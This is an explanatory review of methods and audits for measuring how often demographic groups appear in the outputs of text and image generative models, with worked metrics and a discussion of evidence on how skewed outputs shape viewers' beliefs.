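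Researchers first prompted three image models for portraits of people at work, naming a different combination of ethnicity and gender in each of 68 requests, which produced 2,040 pictures. A program converted each picture into a list of numbers describing the person's appearance, and an algorithm grouped pictures with similar numbers into 24 clusters. The researchers then generated pictures for 146 professions without specifying ethnicity or gender, and assigned each one to a cluster. If few of these pictures fell into a cluster, the models rarely depicted people with that appearance.

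With this method, nobody has to decide whether a particular face is Latino. But researchers still rely on identity labels when they interpret a cluster, because they describe it by the prompts that produced its pictures. Each cluster also mixes several identities, since 24 clusters cannot separate 68 combinations. The prompts named only three genders and used ethnic terms based on the American census. The clusters also depend on how the models depict each group. If a model draws Native Americans only in traditional dress, a Native American accountant in a suit will probably fall into another cluster.

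Luccioni and colleagues also used two programs to describe the profession pictures. One wrote captions, and 98 per cent of them contained a gendered word such as "man". The other described the person's appearance in a word or short phrase, and only 46 per cent of its answers contained a gendered word. Yet for both programs, about 30 per cent of the descriptions that mentioned gender referred to women.

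Newer methods look for skews that researchers did not list in advance. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) describes a program that found ten ways to sort the pictures of each occupation. Its results matched people's judgements about the direction of the skew 72.3 per cent of the time. *SCALEX* (2025) clusters an image model's internal representations of captions rather than its finished pictures. Clustering the outputs alone cannot identify a group that never appears, because that group forms no cluster. Luccioni and colleagues avoided this problem by also generating pictures of named groups.

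### Ratios and entropy

After assigning identities, researchers compare each group's share with a reference. Suppose a model draws 1,000 people in an invented profession, and the reference is the profession's workforce. Each person is a man or a woman and belongs to the ethnic majority or a minority.

| Group | Share of workforce | Share of pictures | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 60% | 80% | 1.33 |
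| Majority women | 22% | 15.5% | 0.70 |
| Minority men | 16% | 4% | 0.25 |
| Minority women | 2% | 0.5% | 0.25 |

The representation ratio is a group's share of the outputs divided by its share of the reference, and a value below 1 means the group is under-represented. Minority men and minority women both appear a quarter as often as they would if the pictures matched the workforce. The ratio makes a small group's shortfall easy to see, but it doesn't show how many pictures are missing, which is 120 for minority men and 15 for minority women. It is also sensitive to chance when a group is small. One more picture of a minority woman would raise that group's ratio from 0.25 to 0.30.

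Entropy measures how evenly the outputs are spread across groups. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, propose it as a measure of diversity for underspecified prompts:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is one group's share of the outputs. Entropy is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and highest when all groups have equal shares. With four groups, the maximum is 1.39. The pictures in the example score 0.62 and the workforce scores 1.01. Some researchers divide by the maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.45 for the pictures.

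Entropy can be computed without a reference distribution, but anyone who treats a higher score as better has in effect chosen equal shares as the target. Entropy also doesn't depend on which group has which share, so it would stay the same if minority women and majority men swapped shares. If majority men replaced the last five minority women, it would fall only from 0.62 to 0.59.

Hao and colleagues use "erasure" for a separate measure, which compares how often a moderated system fails on plain prompts, such as "a CEO", and on prompts that name a group, such as "a female CEO". They want the difference to stay below a limit, but their formula subtracts the failure rate for the named group from the rate for the plain prompt. If the system failed on 2 per cent of plain prompts and 10 per cent of prompts naming women, the result would be −8 percentage points, which is below any positive limit.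 The absolute difference would better fit their stated aim.

### A threshold for erasure

In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (2023), Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues used a threshold when comparing the countries that language models name with the countries where English speakers live. They tested ten models on 127 countries and combined 955 versions of phrases such as "I live in", because the wording affects the result.

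A country belongs to the erasure set if its reference share, here its share of the English speakers, is more than r times its share in the model, where r is a threshold that the researchers choose. They set it at 3, which means a representation ratio below one third. The erasure score then adds up the following amount for every country in the set:

reference share × ln(reference share / model share)

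In the workforce example, minority men and minority women are both in the set, because their reference shares are four times their shares of the pictures. The score is 0.16 × ln 4 + 0.02 × ln 4, or about 0.25. The logarithm depends on the relative shortfall, which is the same for both groups. The weight in front of the logarithm gives the larger group more influence, so minority men contribute about 0.22 of the 0.25.

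The result depends heavily on the threshold. Schwöbel and colleagues chose 3 because it was the whole number that brought the score closest to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence is the same sum over all countries, including over-represented ones, whose terms are negative. The researchers call this choice a mathematical heuristic and note that another threshold might be chosen on legal or ethical grounds. For example, American hiring guidance treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's as substantially different, which corresponds to a threshold of 1.25. In the workforce example, that threshold would add majority women to the erasure set and raise the score to 0.33, while a threshold of 5 would leave the set empty.

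With the threshold at 3, five countries were in the erasure set for all ten models: Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Of the 127 countries studied, 105 were not in any model's erasure set. But the study covered only countries with figures for English speakers. Countries without those figures, many of them in central Africa, could not enter the erasure set however rarely a model mentioned them.

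The score is less useful for counted outputs. If none of the thousand people were minority women, the formula would divide by zero and the score would be infinite. Schwöbel and colleagues avoided this by using the models' probabilities, which are very small for some countries but not zero. They note that text generators often discard unlikely words, so finished text may mention these countries even less than the score suggests.

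### The largest gap over many groups

A model can match the reference on gender and on race separately while leaving out a combination of the two. Suppose the reference has equal numbers of White women, White men, Black women and Black men, but a model draws only White women and Black men, in equal numbers. Half the people it draws are women and half are Black, as in the reference, yet none are Black women.

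Jung and colleagues apply a metric called Multi-Group Proportional Representation, or MPR, that can find such gaps. It is the largest difference over a collection C of rules for defining groups:

MPR = largest value, over all rules c in C, of | average of c over the outputs − average of c over the reference |

Each rule gives every person a number. One rule might give women +1 and men −1. In the workforce example, women make up 24 per cent of the workforce and 16 per cent of the pictures, so this rule averages −0.52 for the workforce and −0.68 for the pictures, a gap of 0.16. The same kind of rule for ethnicity gives a gap of 0.27. If C contains only these two rules, MPR is the larger gap, 0.27.

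A larger collection also includes rules that use both attributes together, so they can give +1 or −1 to each of the four groups separately. The gap is largest when a rule gives +1 to every over-represented group and −1 to every under-represented one. In this example, only majority men are over-represented. The rule's average is 0.20 across the workforce and 0.60 across the pictures, so MPR rises to 0.40.

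With rules of this kind, MPR is twice the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares. In the example, the differences are 20, 6.5, 12 and 1.5 percentage points, which add up to 40, so the distance is 20 points. This means that 200 of the thousand pictures would have to change to match the workforce. For the model that drew only White women and Black men, the distance is 50 points and MPR is 1, even though the gaps for gender and race are both zero.

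Total variation distance gives little weight to small groups. Minority women contribute 1.5 of the 40 points in the example, and would contribute only 2 even if they disappeared entirely. This is why Schwöbel and colleagues preferred a measure based on ratios. MPR can still help researchers find which groups have the largest gaps, because they can inspect the rule that produced the highest value.

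### How many outputs are enough

A group can be missing from a sample by chance. If a model draws a group in 2 per cent of its pictures, each picture has a 98 per cent chance of not showing it. The chance that a hundred pictures all leave it out is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the group at least once, researchers need enough pictures, n, to bring 0.98ⁿ down to 0.05:

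n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

They therefore need 149 pictures. Dividing 3 by the group's share gives a good approximation, so they would need about 3,000 pictures for a group with a share of one in a thousand.

The more groups an auditor checks, the more likely it is that at least one will be missing by chance. If an auditor looks for 20 groups that each have a 2 per cent share, an average of two or three will be missing from a sample of 100 pictures. Finding that at least one group is missing is therefore not evidence of a skew.

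Measuring a group's share of a model's output takes more pictures than seeing the group once. Estimating a 2 per cent share to within one percentage point takes about 750 pictures, and to within half a point about 3,000. In the workforce example, the thousand pictures are enough to show that minority women are under-represented. If their true share of the model's output were 2 per cent, fewer than one in 10,000 sets of that size would include five or fewer of them. A hundred pictures without any minority women would be much weaker evidence. A model with a true share of 0.5 per cent would produce that result 61 per cent of the time, and a model with the correct 2 per cent share would produce it 13 per cent of the time.

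Chance also inflates measures that combine many groups. Two genders, two age bands and seven races make 28 combinations. Suppose a model draws all 28 equally often, as the reference requires. The total variation distance would still average about 21 points in a sample of 100 pictures and about 7 in a sample of 1,000. Jung and colleagues prove more generally that the possible error grows as the rules become more complex and shrinks as the samples grow.

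As attributes are added, the number of combinations soon exceeds any practical sample size. With k yes/no attributes there are 2ᵏ groups, so 10 attributes define 1,024 groups and 27 define about 134 million. Jung and colleagues report over 7 billion for 27 attributes, which would be right if about ten of them had three possible values. Even if there were only 134 million groups, all equally common, researchers would need about 400 million pictures for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any particular one, whereas Jung and colleagues generated 1,000 for each experiment.

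*On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) examines models that use personal details, such as sex or HIV status, to make predictions. It proves that with 19 or more yes/no attributes, even data on 8 billion people would not be enough to verify reliably that using those attributes makes predictions more accurate for every group. This limit does not apply directly to counting who appears, which is an easier task. Nineteen attributes define 524,288 groups, so 8 billion people would average about 15,000 per group, more than enough to notice that a group exists.

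Jung and colleagues use rules that combine only a few attributes at a time. With 27 yes/no attributes, there are 351 pairs, and each pair defines four groups. That makes 1,404 groups, compared with 134 million when all 27 attributes are combined. However, rules limited to pairs cannot detect a gap that appears only when three attributes combine.

### Choosing the reference

More pictures and better labels cannot show whether the reference was a good choice. Jung and colleagues tested pictures of a programmer for the ENIAC, an early computer programmed by six women. Some came from FairDiffusion, a method for balancing the genders in a model's output. Those pictures had an MPR of 0.03 against equal numbers of men and women, close to a perfect match, but 0.32 against the top 100 Google Images results for the prompt.

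The software must have labelled some of the people in the search results as men, although Jung and colleagues describe the results as a women-only reference. They report that unmodified Stable Diffusion, which drew mostly men, scored 0.40 against equal shares and 0.69 against the search results. A reference containing only women would have raised its score by at least 0.5.

The measured erasure of countries also depends heavily on the reference. Schwöbel and colleagues found a score of 0.46 for GPT-NeoX, one of their ten models, when they compared its output with each country's number of English speakers, but only 0.08 when they compared it with how often the model's training text mentioned each country. The model's output largely matched its training data, which differed greatly from the population figures. This difference doesn't establish that the model ought to match the population.

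Liu and colleagues have doubts about the English-speaker reference because the country study does not make clear which unjust pattern the omissions repeat. Without that, they also cannot tell why a model's probabilities are the right thing to measure. Schwöbel and colleagues chose English speakers because the models learned from English text. This is a reason to expect English-speaking countries to appear more often, but not to think that each should appear in proportion to its number of speakers.

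Schwöbel and colleagues give a moral reason for one part of their formula. They weight each country by its reference share because under-predicting a large population affects many users. But English speakers do not necessarily use the model. If the harm depends on how many users are affected, Liu and colleagues' alternative, the users' own countries, would be a better reference.

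## What audits of text and image models have found

Most audits compare a model's outputs with census or workforce figures. Most of these audits find few Black people in the outputs, and the two that looked closely at age find few older people. Image models usually show women less often than they appear in the workforce, while several text models write about them more often.

### Half a million stories from 2023

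The 500,000 stories in *Laissez-Faire Harms* came from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The researchers collected them between August and November 2023, so the results describe models that are now three years old. They used 50 scenarios set in the United States: 15 about students ("learning"), 15 about people at work ("labour"), and 20 about couples, friends or siblings ("love").

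Each scenario had two prompts. The power-neutral prompt did not rank anyone, such as a request for a story about a student who does well in science. The power-laden prompt put one character in a stronger position than another, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one. Every model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times.

The researchers used the power-neutral stories to measure who appears by default. White characters made up between 71 and 84 per cent of the total, depending on the model and the area, and no other racial group exceeded 13.2 per cent. Measured against the American population, the median representation ratio for White characters was 1.25 in stories about students and 1.34 in stories about work. Every other racial group had a median ratio well below 1. In stories about work, the ratio was 0.66 for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and 0.22 for Middle Eastern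 and North African people. (The last figure is less certain, because the researchers had to estimate that group's share of the population from a different source.)

Women appeared slightly more often than in the population, with a ratio of 1.07. Characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5 per cent of characters in every model except ChatGPT 3.5, where they made up 3.9 per cent of the students. Their median ratio was 0.10, meaning they appeared at a tenth of their census share. Same-gender couples and couples with a non-binary partner appeared in under 3 per cent of the romance stories. The ratio was 0.28 for couples of two women and 0.04 for couples of two non-binary people. Each model wrote 8,000 power-neutral romance stories, so chance cannot explain gaps this large.

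Many of the missing groups appeared when a prompt called for a weaker character. The table shows how often some names occurred in the stories about students. Each column is based on 75,000 stories.

| Name and most likely group | Power-neutral | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah (White) | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John (White) | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria (Latina) | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
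| Juan (Latino) | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Ahmed (Middle Eastern or North African) | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari (Black) | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Counting names without looking at roles would hide this pattern. Maria and John appear about equally often across the three columns (14,494 and 14,159 times), but 94 per cent of the Marias are struggling students, compared with 21 per cent of the Johns. Amari is an exception. The name comes mostly from PaLM 2, which repeatedly gave it to a star student.

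*Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, a later version of the study by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, reports that female characters were more likely to be the star student in every subject, including mathematics, but more likely to hold the weaker position in workplace stories. Asian women appeared in the weaker role 3.75 times as often as in the stronger one at work, but less than half as often at school.

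The later version's summary describes the models as "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to omit or subordinate minority characters. That fits the most extreme results about roles, such as Claude 2.0 casting Latino boys as struggling students about 1,300 times as often as star students. The omissions were smaller, since at the lowest median ratio, 0.04, a group appeared one twenty-fifth as often as expected.

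### Characters from other countries

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same 500,000 stories for characters linked to a country other than the United States. Only 210 of the 250,000 power-neutral stories had such a character, which is fewer than one in a thousand. The paper reports the share as 1.8 per cent because it counts only the 11,830 power-neutral stories that mention a foreign country at all, often as a cuisine or a holiday destination. It compares this share with the 14.3 per cent of Americans who were born abroad. Neither share is directly comparable with the census figure, because a character in a hundred-word story can be an immigrant without the story mentioning it.

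In the power-laden stories, 145 of these characters held the stronger role and 8,919 held the weaker one. Italy accounted for 42 per cent of the mentions in the stronger role, and nearly all of those stories were about someone teaching a friend or partner to cook Italian food. No character in the stronger role had a link to an African country.

The prompts contributed to this imbalance because they described the stronger character as American. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second test with GPT-4.1 Nano, a newer and smaller OpenAI model. They rewrote the power-laden prompts so that the stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn, and collected 292,500 stories. Only 172 stories gave a character a nationality that the prompt had not mentioned, and that character always held the weaker role. Prompts with an American as the stronger character produced 21 of these stories,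 more than the prompts for any other country.

Those 21 stories are 1.4 per cent of the 1,500 with an American in the stronger role. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the newer model differs little from the older ones, for which they report 1.8 per cent. But they calculated that figure from all 500,000 stories, half of which had no weaker role to fill. Among the 250,000 power-laden stories, the figure is 3.6 per cent, more than twice the newer model's rate. However, one small model is weak evidence that newer models in general have improved.

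### Women and men at work

Some text models now over-represent women in jobs that men dominate. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, including each worker's name, age, gender and ethnicity. They compared more than a million profiles with official workforce figures for 2023.

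The models usually gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up all of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99 per cent of those from GPT-4 and 89 per cent of those from Gemini. In 137 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the more common gender in the profiles was also the majority gender in the real workforce.

In the other 27 combinations, the model reversed the majority gender, in 20 cases from male to female. Women are 23 per cent of American chefs, but every model made most of its chefs women. Gemini went furthest, making women 85 per cent of its software developers, compared with 20 per cent in the workforce, and 78 per cent of its engineers, compared with 15 per cent. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the models' developers overcorrected when tuning for diversity. This is plausible, but the audit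 did not compare the models before and after tuning.

Stories show a similar shift. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) collected 7,950 stories about 106 occupations from each of ten language models. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only 5. Averaged across occupations, the share of men was lower in every model's stories than in the workforce. An earlier study of ChatGPT by Spillner, cited in *Neutrality Bites* (2026), also found that women were overrepresented in some male-dominated fields.

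It is less clear whether the four models that van der Linden and colleagues tested over-represent women overall. Women's average share across the 41 occupations was above their share of the workforce. But a statistical analysis of all the data estimated that, for an occupation where women hold 36 per cent of the jobs, their share in the models' outputs would be 6.1 percentage points lower. Separate analyses of each model put women above the workforce figure for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, and below it for Gemini, even though Gemini reversed male majorities in more occupations than the other models did. The results for individual occupations are easier to interpret than any of these summaries.

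Image models mostly err in the other direction, as Stable Diffusion did in Gupta and Brown's tests. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that the image generator Midjourney depicted a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt did not specify gender. Eight of those 11 have published workforce figures, and women are the majority in all of them except newscaster. A user who asks a text model for a story about an engineer and an image model for a picture of one may therefore get results skewed in opposite directions.

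### Conflicting results on race

The audits of text also differ on White people. White people were over-represented in the 2023 stories but under-represented in the workers' profiles, by 31 percentage points relative to the workforce. The profiles also under-represented Black workers by 9 points, and over-represented Hispanic workers by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Both audits tested a version of GPT-4, so newer models cannot fully explain the difference.

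The two audits also measured race differently. The story audit inferred it from first names, while the profiles had an ethnicity field, and having to fill it in may have changed what the models wrote.

Part of the White shortfall also comes from the labels. American workforce figures record Hispanic origin separately from race, so the same person can count as both White and Hispanic. The models gave more than 99 per cent of people a single label. Even if a model had generated the right mix of workers, labelling the Hispanic ones only "Hispanic" would have lowered its measured share of White workers. The share of cooks with more than one label is also 33 percentage points higher in the workforce figures than in the profiles. The same overlap probably explains much of this gap, which Van der Linden and colleagues interpret as the near-complete erasure of mixed-race people.

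The shortage of Black workers is harder to attribute to labels. All four models showed a similar shortage, about 11 percentage points in a typical occupation. In GPT-4's profiles, Black workers appeared mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. A 9-point average loss also removes a far larger share of a small group than of a large one. The models' tendency to assign one kind of person to each job could be extreme for race too, even in Gemini, which had the most varied output. Its overall racial variety was close to that of the workforce, yet 99.9 per cent of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

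### Faces from eight image models

The first large group of image audits dates from 2023. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* summarises several of them, including studies by Bianchi and others and by Ghosh and Caliskan. Both studies found that image models tended to draw White people when the prompt did not specify race. Bianchi and others generated 100 pictures for each of ten prompts, and also compared pictures of America and Africa with pictures whose prompts named no place. In the same year, Luccioni and colleagues found that men outnumbered women in the images they studied. These studies established the problem, but later models have replaced the ones they tested.

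Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, audited eight models released between 2023 and 2025, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They asked each model for 1,000 front-facing portraits of a person under each of seven conditions, six that named an emotion and one that did not, for a total of 56,000 faces. A face classifier estimated gender, race and age. The comparison with the world's population uses only the 8,000 faces generated without a named emotion.

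The first four models in the table are Western and the next four are Chinese.

| Model | Women | Under 40 | Black | Black women under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 36.0% | 78.5% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Proteus | 3.0% | 91.6% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 17.2% | 97.4% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| SANA | 95.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunyuan | 82.2% | 94.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 82.1% | 20.1% | 1.7% |
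| Kolors | 46.2% | 93.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 98.1% | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| World population | 49.7% | 62.7% | 16.9% | 5.3% |

All eight models drew too many young people by this standard. In six of them, more than 80 per cent of the faces were of people aged 20 to 39. When the researchers grouped people into 24 combinations of gender, race and age, seven of the eight rarest were of people aged 60 or over.

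The models had no common gender skew. On average, women made up 42 per cent of the faces, fairly close to their share of the world population, but individual models ranged from 3 to 95 per cent. The paper reports similar biases in Western and Chinese models, but the two groups' averages are close partly because opposite skews within each group cancel out.

White people make up about 11 per cent of the world's population by the researchers' estimate, but more than 80 per cent of the faces generated by the image models Proteus, SANA and Kolors. The estimate is rough because, for most countries, the researchers assigned the entire population to a single racial group. They also merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into one category because the classifier could not reliably tell them apart, so the audit cannot show whether any one of those groups was missing.

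### Young Black women

Wei and colleagues draw particular attention to Black women under 40. They estimated an expected share of 5.3 per cent by multiplying the world's shares of people under 40, women and Black people, which assumes that the three traits are unrelated. The true share is probably higher, because sub-Saharan Africa has an unusually young population. The eight models averaged 1.3 per cent, and four drew no Black women under 40. Without Wan2.1, the only model to exceed the expected share, the average falls to 0.6 per cent.

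In Proteus, SANA, Hunyuan and Kolors, fewer than 1 in 100 faces were Black, so an audit of race alone would have found the problem. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a reasonable number of Black people, but only 6 of its 1,000 faces were young Black women. If the traits were unrelated, its overall shares of women, Black people and people under 40 would give about 23. Wan2.1 drew 64 instead of about 93, although it still exceeded the world figure. The researchers report the same kind of gap for FLUX (19 instead of 25) and Qwen-Image (17 instead of 21), but those differences are small enough to be chance.

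### A different reference, language or emotion

Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison with regional populations, using American and European figures for the Western models and Chinese figures for the Chinese ones. This reduced the excess of White faces in the Western models and brought FLUX and SANA closer to the reference. Most of the Chinese models still produced a far smaller share of Asian faces than China's population has, but about 90 per cent of Hunyuan's faces were Asian. The models overrepresented young adults whichever population the researchers used, which makes this the audit's most secure result.

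Prompting the Chinese models in Chinese did not remove their skews. The share of White faces rose in Hunyuan, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1. In Kolors, switching to a Chinese prompt reduced the share of women from 46.2 per cent of faces to 0.3 per cent, although the prompt did not mention gender.

Naming an emotion in the prompt also changed who appeared. On average across the models, people aged 40 to 59 were 7.5 per cent of the faces when the prompt did not mention an emotion and 53.8 per cent when it asked for an angry person. Asking for a disgusted person raised the share of White faces from 49 to 81 per cent and cut the share of Asian faces from 26 to 2 per cent. All four negative emotions in the study (anger, disgust, fear and sadness) increased the share of men. So the models can draw middle-aged people without being asked to, but they mostly do so when the prompt names an unpleasant emotion.

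### Places and surnames in American pictures

*A Proxy-Based Method* tested whether image models respond to indirect signs of race. Its 150 prompts named an occupation, a place (as in "a person from Baltimore") or a surname. The researchers generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of three models: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX Schnell. They then compared the results with American census data.

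All three models under-represented Black people. Imagen drew the fewest, 172 in about 15,000 pictures. It fell short of the census share for every prompt where Black people were more than 5 per cent of the real group, including prompts that named a mostly Black city. Its largest shortfalls were for places and surnames where Black people were more than 40 per cent of the group.

Compared with the US census, Imagen and FLUX over-represented White people, while Stable Diffusion under-represented them and drew many more Asian people. The researchers point out that Stable Diffusion's mix was closer to that of the world population. It was the furthest of the three models from the census but had the widest range of skin tones and the darkest average, so choosing a model for its closeness to the census would mean rejecting the one with the most varied skin tones.

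The results for Hispanic people are weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the pictures, often labelled people Hispanic when human reviewers called them White, and the two reviewers also disagreed with each other about this category. The audit used the cheaper, faster versions of the models, so the more expensive versions may behave differently.

### Age in generated stories

Middle-aged people are nearly as scarce in text as in pictures. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 for 500-word stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking, making friends and paying off debt. In the 198 stories whose prompt called only for "a person", the main characters had a median age of 30, and only 6 per cent were aged 40 to 59.

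Only about a quarter of these stories stated an age, so another model, Claude Opus 5.5, estimated ages for the rest from clues such as retirement or career stage. The median was also 30 among the stories that stated an age, which suggests the estimates did not create the pattern.

Fifteen of Gemini's 66 stories had a main character aged 60 or older, compared with none of the 132 stories from GPT-5 and Llama. Main characters' median age was 26 in stories about career growth and 38 in stories about new technology.

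Asking for an older person did not produce middle-aged characters either. The median age was 72 when the prompt specified "an older adult" and 23 when it specified "a younger adult". A user who wants a 50-year-old main character would probably have to specify that age.

### Countries and cultures

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports that image models gave pictures a modern, American look when the prompt did not name a country. Schwöbel and colleagues found that text models can also underrepresent particular countries.

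Generative models can give a narrow picture of a country's people even when the prompt names the country. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) generated 644 pictures of people from 208 nationalities doing everyday activities. The people wore traditional dress in 53 per cent of the pictures in one scenario and 27 per cent in the other, and the rate varied by region. With about three pictures per nationality, the sample is large enough to compare regions but too small to show much about any single country. *TALES* (2025) examined 540 generated stories about India and found that 88 per cent misrepresented its cultures, which is a problem of accuracy more than of missing groups.

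### Groups without reliable counts

Indigenous Americans barely appear in these audits. *Laissez-Faire Harms* looked for them by first name but found hardly any. It then searched the stories for the names of particular Native and Pacific Islander nations, most of which never appeared. The profile audit had no Indigenous category, and *A Proxy-Based Method* put Indigenous people under "other". Neither of these last two audits would detect a model that stopped depicting them altogether.

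None of the counts above cover disability, caste or religion. Some researchers include disabled people by naming a disability in the prompt. A 2025 study by Wilson and others, described in *A Proxy-Based Method*, used prompts naming a long list of stigmatised identities and measured the skin tones in the resulting pictures. This method shows how a model depicts people when asked for them, but not how often they appear in response to an underspecified prompt. Most of these audits use American racial categories, which don't include caste, so even a very large sample would not reveal a missing caste.

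Transgender people are also hard to count, since a transgender woman whom a story calls "she" looks the same in the data as any other woman. Class is rarely measured either. Professional writers who tried a story-writing tool for *Fabula* (2026) said that its characters tended to be White, middle class or cisgender (not transgender) when the writers left those details open. These interview remarks suggest what an audit could look for, but they do not measure any group's share of the output. The counts above cover only text and still pictures, so generated video is another gap.

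## How absence is said to cause harm, and the evidence

Audits count who appears in a model's outputs, but they don't show how those outputs affect the people who see them or the people missing from them. Chien and Danks criticise most research on representational harm for the same omission. They examined the types of harm that researchers commonly name, such as stereotyping and erasure, and found that all but one are defined by observable behaviour rather than by what happens in people's minds. Such definitions leave unclear whether a skewed output causes inequality or only reflects it.

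People who consider absence harmful give four separate arguments. The first is that viewers learn from the outputs who belongs in a role. The second is that members of missing groups feel excluded or lower their ambitions. The third is that skewed outputs spread into the culture and into the data that train later models. The fourth is that leaving a group out is a slight to its members' equal standing whatever effects follow, so it is the only argument that does not require evidence of effects.

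### Learning who belongs in a role

For a skewed model to cause harm in this way, people have to see its outputs, the outputs have to change their beliefs, and the new beliefs have to be mistaken or lead to unfair treatment. Most experiments test whether beliefs change.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether seeing AI-generated pictures changes who people think is likely to be a financial manager. They prompted Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races hold only 44 per cent of these jobs. In each of 100 rounds, participants saw photographs of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black) and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed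 the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. Some of the 100 participants served as a control group and viewed abstract patterns instead.

After seeing the generated pictures, participants chose the White man in 38.2 per cent of rounds, up from 32.4 per cent. More than half of this gain came from Asian women, whose share fell from 20.2 to 17.1 per cent. In the control group, the share of White men fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. Participants' choices moved about a ninth of the way from the initial 32.4 per cent to the 85 per cent share of White men in the pictures.

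Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task. But participants knew that the pictures showed financial managers, and they answered the same question right afterwards. Some may have treated the pictures as a hint about how to answer, without changing their minds about the profession.

Other experiments use ordinary web images. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 American adults searched Google. One group looked for pictures of occupations, another for news text about them, and a control group for unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated occupations from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The picture group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint than those of either other group. If the scale measured the share of men in a job, this would be a difference of 3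 percentage points. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the text group rated at −0.32 and the picture group at −0.62.

The effect may be larger when people know little about a job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans what looked like image search results for four obscure trades, including "peruker", an old word for a wigmaker. Some sets had nine men for every woman and others had equal numbers. Participants initially assumed that a man was more likely to do each job. After the equal sets, 58 per cent of answers named a woman as more likely, compared with 31 per cent after the male-dominated sets. Participants also had to choose a man or a woman to hire for each trade, and they chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after an equal set.

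Most of that difference came from the equal sets, which changed participants' assumptions. The male-dominated sets had no detectable effect on participants' existing beliefs. In a second experiment, with 137 participants, a male-dominated set did strengthen the assumption that the worker was a man. A set with seven women for every three men had about three times as large an effect in the opposite direction. Much of the problem with a male-dominated output may therefore be that it fails to correct an existing belief. Calling this failure a harm assumes the model ought to have corrected the belief.

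These results also mean that pictures can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a group's numbers. If readers learn from a text model that writes most of its engineers as women, as Gemini did, they will overestimate the number of women in engineering.

Pictures can also affect beliefs about age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* describes an experiment with 459 participants. According to Science Media Centre Spain, searching Google for pictures of occupations widened the age gap people perceived between working men and women by 5.46 years, although census data show no such gap. Walsh, reporting for the University of California, adds that participants recommended hiring younger people for jobs they saw as female-dominated.

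### Experiments with AI text and faces

The evidence on text concerns how people are described, not how often they appear. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 participants. Participants chose words to describe the character of strangers in photographs, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. In two of the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote character descriptions around traits that the researchers had selected. Advice that fitted gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias.

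Allan and colleagues found that stereotyped advice spread more easily than advice that challenged stereotypes. Vlasceanu and Amodio found the reverse with pictures of obscure trades. This may be because people have firm expectations about men's and women's characters but hardly any about wigmakers. If so, the results for trades may overstate how easily a balanced set of pictures would change beliefs about doctors or nurses.

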